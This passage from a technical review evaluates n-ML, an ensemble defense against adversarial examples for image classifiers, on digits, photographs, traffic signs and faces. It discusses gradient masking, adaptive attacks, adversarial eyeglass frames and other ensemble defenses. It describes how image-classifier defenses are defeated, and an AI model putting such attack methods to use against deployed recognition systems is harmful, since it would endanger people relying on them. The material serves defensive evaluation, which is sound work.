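White-box attacks were more successful. On MNIST, 18-ML let through about a third as many attacks as adversarial training did, but it misclassified or rejected 4.78% of benign digits, compared with 0.75% for adversarial training.

Which is better depends on how one weighs these two kinds of failure. Tramèr combines them in a single measure that works for defenses with or without the option to abstain. A defense succeeds on an image if it classifies the original correctly and, for every alteration within the allowed size, either gives the correct label or abstains. Rejecting the original counts as a failure, so a defense cannot score well by rejecting everything. At the quoted threshold, 18-ML fails on between 4.78% and 6.08% of images, depending on how many of the images it fails on when benign are also successfully attacked, so it scores between 93.92%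 and 95.22%. Adversarial training scores about 96.3%, since it gives a wrong label to 3.70% of attacked images. Both scores assume that PGD found every successful attack, so they are upper estimates.

On this measure, adversarial training does slightly better than 18-ML on MNIST. Tramèr's theorem suggests comparing a detector at one perturbation size with a classifier at half that size. Applying it as well would widen the lead, because the adversarially trained network would then face changes of only 0.15, which could only raise its score. 18-ML might have a better combined score at a lower threshold, but the researchers give no figures for one.

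For CIFAR10, the n-ML paper only plots the white-box results. It reports no clear best defense there or on MNIST, because some defenses had slightly higher benign accuracy and others stopped slightly more attacks. Madry and colleagues reported that the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% when the attacker had full access and ran PGD for 20 steps, so it misclassified more than half of the attacked photographs. If n-ML was only slightly better or worse, white-box attackers must have beaten it on a large share of photographs too. In that case, the ensemble design, which let through no black-box attacks on CIFAR10, would offer only partial protection once its parameters leaked.

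n-ML achieved its best white-box result on GTSRB. At most 42 of 512 images led to a successful attack while 18-ML kept a benign accuracy of up to 93.19%, and no other defense came close to this combination. This accuracy was still considerably lower than the 99.38% that normal networks reach. Sharif and colleagues suggest that n-ML did well because 43 classes leave many derangements to choose from. This is plausible, because the wrong labels of 18 members can spread over 42 classes instead of nine, so fewer members share the same one. But the members followed their derangements only about half the time on this dataset. Another possible explanation is that traffic-sign networks differ so much in their weaknesses that a single change seldom fools many of them, however they are trained. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

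The researchers also ran a small test on MNIST with changes limited to a Euclidean length of 3, using ensembles trained for this kind of attack. 9-ML had a benign accuracy of 98.56% and an attack success rate of about 0% in both the black-box and grey-box settings. In the white-box setting, 18-ML had a benign accuracy of 97.46% and an attack success rate of 1.40%. For per-pixel changes on MNIST, they report a lower benign accuracy, 95.22%, at a similar attack success rate. The results show that the training method also works when changes are measured by Euclidean length, but not that it is better than other defenses, which the researchers did not test against these attacks.

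### Adversarial eyeglasses

The face-recognition test is closer to an attack that somebody might carry out. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to train a neural network to produce adversarial examples that meet further requirements. Here the network draws patterned eyeglass frames that fool a face-recognition system and look like real designs. An attacker could print and wear the frames, but for the n-ML test Sharif added them to photographs digitally. He expects printed frames to be less successful, because the digital version gives the attacker exact control over every pixel.

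He chose five men and five women with about 800 photographs each. Adding ordinary eyeglasses to the test photographs lowered a normal network's accuracy only from 98.16% to 97.24%. He then attacked 30 test photographs. For each one, he trained nine generators, one for each of the other people, and used each to generate 48 pairs of eyeglasses. The attack succeeded if the ensemble gave any of the 432 altered photographs the wrong name.

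| Attacker | Defense | Benign accuracy | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 9-ML | 95.27% | 29 of 30 |
| Grey-box | 9-ML | 94.35% | 17 of 30 (56.67%) |
| White-box | 18-ML | 92.64% | 14 of 30 |
| White-box | Normal network | 98.16% | 0 of 30 |

These rates are very uncertain because the test used only 30 photographs. The true success rate could be as high as 17% for the black-box attack, about 25% to 63% for the grey-box attack, and about 34% to 72% for the white-box attack on 18-ML. The last two ranges overlap too much to show whether knowing the parameters helped the attacker. The test does show that 18-ML is better than no defense, and that n-ML protected faces much less well than it protected digits or traffic signs.

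The black-box result is also less impressive than it looks, because the attacker's surrogate was the same normal network that Sharif had used to make the ensemble's adversarial training examples. The members had therefore already learned to deal with eyeglasses designed to fool that network. In the earlier black-box tests, the attacker used architectures that had played no part in the training. This difference can matter a lot. On MNIST, the members followed their derangements far less often when the adversarial examples came from unfamiliar networks. Sharif mentions for comparison that 63.33% of similar attacks succeeded against an undefended network that recognized ten people, but those attacks came from a network with a different architecture, in an earlier experiment with far fewer photographs per person.

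Sharif does not explain why n-ML did worse on faces, but a plausible cause is the small adversarial training set. It contained about two altered versions of each photograph, all made against a single network, whereas the CIFAR10 set had 36 versions of each image and the GTSRB set had 168, all made against three networks. The face-recognition members may not have been trained on enough adversarial eyeglasses to learn what each target person's frames have in common. Sharif did not test whether a larger set would help.

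Another possible cause is that all 18 members had the same architecture, while the other tests used three. Eyeglasses made to fool one architecture can work poorly against another. In an earlier experiment, Sharif found that frames made to fool OpenFace networks, the type used here, fooled VGG networks in only 10% to 12% of attempts. But frames made to fool VGG networks fooled OpenFace networks in at least 63% of attempts, so mixing architectures might help only against some attacks.

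The attack itself may also be harder to resist. The frames cover a small part of the picture but can change the pixels there by any amount, whereas a CIFAR10 attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255. The attacker also had 432 attempts per photograph instead of nine. Sharif did not vary these factors separately, so it is unclear whether better training would fix the problem or whether n-ML is inherently weaker against large changes to a small area.

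## How far the robustness claim can be trusted

When PGD fails to fool an ensemble, there are two possible reasons. Either no allowed change to the image would work, or one would and PGD did not find it. A user of n-ML cares about the share of images for which such a change exists. For a test set $T$ this share is

$$V(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(x,c_x)\in T} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ has } F(x') \notin \{c_x, \text{abstain}\}\big]$$

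where $F$ is the ensemble's output, $c_x$ is the true class of $x$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An attack can overlook a change that works, but it cannot succeed where none exists, so every measured success rate is a lower estimate of $V(\varepsilon)$. The white-box figures for n-ML, such as 1.30% on MNIST, are therefore minimums, and how close they come to the truth depends on how good the attack was.

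### When gradients mislead the attack

PGD works only if the gradient points towards changes that help the attacker. Some defenses make the gradient useless for this without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined a network whose layers keep only their largest values and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values survive, so the loss jumps abruptly and stays almost flat between jumps. The gradient describes only the flat stretch around the current input and doesn't show where the next jump is. The network's designers intended this effect, and with adversarial training the network reportedly classified 50.0% of attacked CIFAR10 photographs correctly. An attack that averaged gradients over many nearby points cut this to 0.16%.

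That network was one of thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues chose from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the inventors had tried adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense. Tramèr and colleagues still found stronger attacks on all thirteen, using only well-known techniques. They did not test n-ML, which had appeared two months before their paper.

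n-ML has no component that is meant to hide gradients, but its training could make the attacker's search harder in a similar way. The members' conflicting derangements may make their gradients partly cancel out when an attack combines them. PGD could then stall even though some other change would win enough votes.

### More steps, more starts and larger changes

The simplest check for a stalled attack is to run it for longer and from several random starting points. Tramèr and colleagues did this with Ensemble Diversity, a defense that trains several networks to differ in the probabilities they give to wrong labels. Its originally reported accuracy on CIFAR10 was 48.4% against ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut the accuracy to 26%. Running 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Using three starts per image lowered it to 7%, and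 repeated runs of a different kind of attack lowered it to zero.

Sharif and colleagues ran their attacks for only 40 steps and report no restarts. They did target every wrong class separately, which Tramèr and colleagues also do to strengthen their own attacks. However, Tramèr and colleagues criticize an evaluation with 20 to 40 steps and no repetitions, because the attacks might not have run long enough to reach full strength. Forty steps may have been enough against n-ML, but showing this would require a longer run with about the same success rate.

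A second check is to allow larger changes. $V(\varepsilon)$ can never fall as $\varepsilon$ grows, because every change allowed at a smaller size is still allowed at a larger one. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier that always answers gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. If its measured accuracy is higher, the attack is failing. Tramèr and colleagues spotted gradient masking in one ensemble because its inventors had reported nearly 40% accuracy at this size.

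An ensemble that can abstain could reject the grey image, so the end point for n-ML is a change of 1, which lets an attacker replace a photograph of a horse with a real photograph of a ship. The ensemble has to accept real photographs of ships to be useful. A sound attack should therefore approach 100% success as the allowed change approaches 1. Sharif and colleagues report no white-box results for changes above 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on the other datasets.

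### Attacks that query the system

Sharif and colleagues left out query attacks, which use a system's answers instead of its gradients, because they considered them weaker than white-box attacks. That is true when the gradients are informative, since one gradient gives information about every pixel and a single answer gives much less. But when the gradients are masked, query attacks are no longer necessarily weaker. An attacker with full access can also use queries, so a white-box test that tries only PGD may miss a stronger attack.

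Decision trees are an extreme case because they have no useful gradients. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) attacked an ensemble of tree models that detects network intrusions. Gradient attacks could not run against it, but an attack that used only the ensemble's final decisions succeeded 99.74% of the time.

Query attacks also matter for attackers who lack the parameters. Someone who can show pictures to a door camera and see whether the door opens has more information than the grey-box attacker in the n-ML tests, who relied entirely on transfer. Tramèr and colleagues warn that transfer is often a weak test, because networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if their training started from different random values. The low grey-box success rates are therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do with repeated access to the real ensemble.

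Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, train between three and eight networks so that attacks on one transfer poorly to the others, and then deploy each network separately. They accept that an attacker with full access to one network can fool it, and aim only to stop the same attack from working on the others. An n-ML ensemble keeps all its members in one place, so a white-box attacker has access to every one of them and doesn't need an attack on one to transfer to the rest.

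Sharif and colleagues promised to release their implementation "upon publication". With the code, an outside evaluator could rebuild the ensembles and run all of these checks.

### What the derangements leave uncontrolled

Gradient masking aside, there is a reason to expect that a determined attacker could find weaknesses that n-ML's training did not address. Adversarial training chooses the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimize

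$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c_x)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{Loss}_\theta(x+\delta, c_x)\Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets means that training keeps searching for the change $\delta$ that most harms the current network's performance. The search is imperfect, but when the network develops a new weakness, later training steps can find and correct it.

The n-ML loss has no such maximum and instead averages over a fixed set of adversarial examples. Training therefore doesn't search for weaknesses that a member develops but the reference networks lacked. The set holds 36 altered versions of each CIFAR10 photograph. Within 8/255 of a photograph, each of its 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 levels, so there are as many as $17^{3072}$ possible images, or about $10^{3780}$. Adversarial training also uses only a tiny fraction of these, but it chooses them by searching for the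 current network's mistakes.

A derangement therefore determines a member's answer only for changes that resemble those in the training set. An attacker can look for other kinds of changes. Every member has learned from benign images to label ships as ships, so if a small change gave a photograph of a horse the features by which the members recognize a ship, without the features they associate with an attack, they would all vote for "ship".

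Tramèr and colleagues beat another detector in much this way. It relied on random noise affecting adversarial examples more than normal images, and its inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR10. Tramèr's team searched for altered images that produced the same internal scores as a real image of another class and held up under noise. These images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them. Its inventors had assumed that all adversarial examples would share the peculiarities of standard ones.

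The same approach would be harder against 18-ML, because the altered image would have to work on at least ten networks at once. The white-box test on n-ML did allow some search of this kind, since PGD attacked the members directly and could find changes unlike those in the training set. But an attack needs only $\tau$ members to agree on a wrong label, so it gains nothing by optimizing against the rest. The attack that Sharif and colleagues describe counts the votes only after the search, and one whose loss took the threshold into account might have done better.

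### Other ensembles under stronger attacks

Three of the thirteen defenses were ensembles. All three did much worse on CIFAR10 when Tramèr and colleagues attacked them.

| Defense | Accuracy its inventors reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Output codes | 57% (changes up to 0.031) | under 5% (0.031) |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48.4% (0.01) | 0% (0.01) |
| EMPIR | 13.5% (0.1) | 1.5% (0.031) |

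EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues' new attack averaged the three networks' probabilities. They knew that averaging was a poor match for a majority vote, but the attack worked.

The output-code ensemble is the closest of the three to n-ML. Each of its networks learns to sort the classes into two randomly chosen groups, and the pattern of answers across all the networks identifies the class. Giving the networks different tasks was supposed to keep adversarial examples from transferring between them. Much of the apparent robustness came from numerically unstable steps in the code that made the gradients unreliable. Removing these steps and using a better loss brought accuracy under attack below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels from five starting points brought it below 5%.

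Unlike n-ML, this ensemble always gives an answer, choosing the class whose pattern is nearest, and its training does not assign wrong labels to adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether it would become more robust if it rejected every input whose pattern did not match a class exactly. This is close to asking whether an n-ML ensemble that requires unanimity would withstand an equally careful attack.

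Adding members does not necessarily make an ensemble more robust. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) studied a defense in which each network learns from images transformed in a different way, such as by rotation, blurring or compression. When all the transformations were reversible, PGD examples made against one network reduced the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.64% on average. With irreversible transformations, accuracy stayed around 50%, and the number of networks made little difference. They attribute the remaining robustness to the transformations rather than the vote.

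The results from computer security are similar. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 detectors, including three kinds of ensemble, on data about network intrusions, malware and spam. On the intrusion data, PGD fooled an ensemble of neural networks 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.48% for a single simple network. An adaptive attack that combined several methods and weighted them to suit the target succeeded against the ensembles more than half the time. Adversarial training stopped over 95% of attacks in a basic test, but it protected mainly against the kind of attack used in training. The ensembles were not trained to disagree, so these results are weaker evidence against n-ML than against plain voting.

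### Voting on traffic signs

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) also tests plain voting on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset on which n-ML achieved its best white-box result. The researchers trained three networks with different architectures in the normal way and combined their answers by several rules. A weighted vote gives more influence to networks that make fewer dangerous mistakes, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80. A weighted soft vote also uses each network's probabilities. They attacked half of the test set, about 6,300 images, with ten steps of PGD and changes of up to 0.03, slightly less than the 8/255 used for n-ML.

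| System | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Dangerous mistakes under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.28% | 46.90% | 539 |
| VGG16 alone | 97.34% | 56.77% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.16% | 55.47% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.89% | 61.74% | 338 |
| Weighted vote | 98.16% | 60.74% | 62 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.35% | 62.20% | 48 |

Gao and colleagues compare the votes with AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks, which makes the gain look like 15 percentage points. Compared with VGG16, the gain is about five points. Even that may overstate the gain, because the ensemble probably faced an easier attack than the single networks did. Without an attack, the weighted vote matches EfficientNetB0 exactly, including the number of mistakes of each kind. EfficientNetB0 probably held more than half of the total weight, as it did in an earlier experiment, and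 so decided every vote. If so, the two should also match under attack, but the weighted vote scores 60.74% and EfficientNetB0 alone scores 55.47%, so they must have received different attacked images.

Gao and colleagues do not state which network they used to make the attack images for the ensemble. If they used AlexNet, their baseline and the ensemble's weakest member, they measured how well attacks on that network transfer to the others and did not attack the vote itself. Plain voting still misread about 38% of the signs, so it does not seem to protect traffic-sign recognition well even against a fairly weak attack.

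The majority system used AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagreed, which probably accounts for many of its 338 dangerous mistakes. A system that abstained on disagreement would have flagged those signs instead, which supports n-ML's use of abstention.

### Ensembles that kept some robustness

Some ensembles withstand strong attacks, usually because their members have had adversarial training. In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) combined eight small networks and trained the ensemble further using adversarial examples that fooled it as a whole. They gave each example, with its correct label, to one member, usually one that already handled it relatively well. They then tested the ensemble with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes several variants of PGD and a query attack. On CIFAR10, their best ensemble correctly classified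 84.96% of benign images and 40.36% of images attacked with changes of up to 8/255.

Deng and Mu built this ensemble on Ensemble Diversity, a method whose accuracy Tramèr and colleagues reduced to zero with changes only a third as large. In Deng and Mu's tests, Ensemble Diversity kept 35.53% accuracy even before their improvements. The difference is probably due to adversarial training, since they studied ensembles of adversarially trained networks. The ensemble itself may add little. Under 20 steps of PGD, their best ensemble reached 46.27% accuracy, while the single adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues released in 2017 reached 45.8%. This comparison is rough because the architectures differ.

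n-ML trains on adversarial examples too, but it teaches its members to give them wrong labels, so there is no reason to expect the same benefit. Nor can one set the 40.36% directly beside n-ML's figures. It counts correct labels, whereas n-ML's attack success rate counts wrong labels that the ensemble did not reject. An ensemble that rejected every attacked image would score 0% on both measures, which is the worst possible result on the first and the best possible on the second. The attacks differ as well, since AutoAttack is a harder test than 40 steps of PGD. A fair comparison would run attacks of equal strength on both systems and report how many images each one labels correctly, labels wrongly and rejects.
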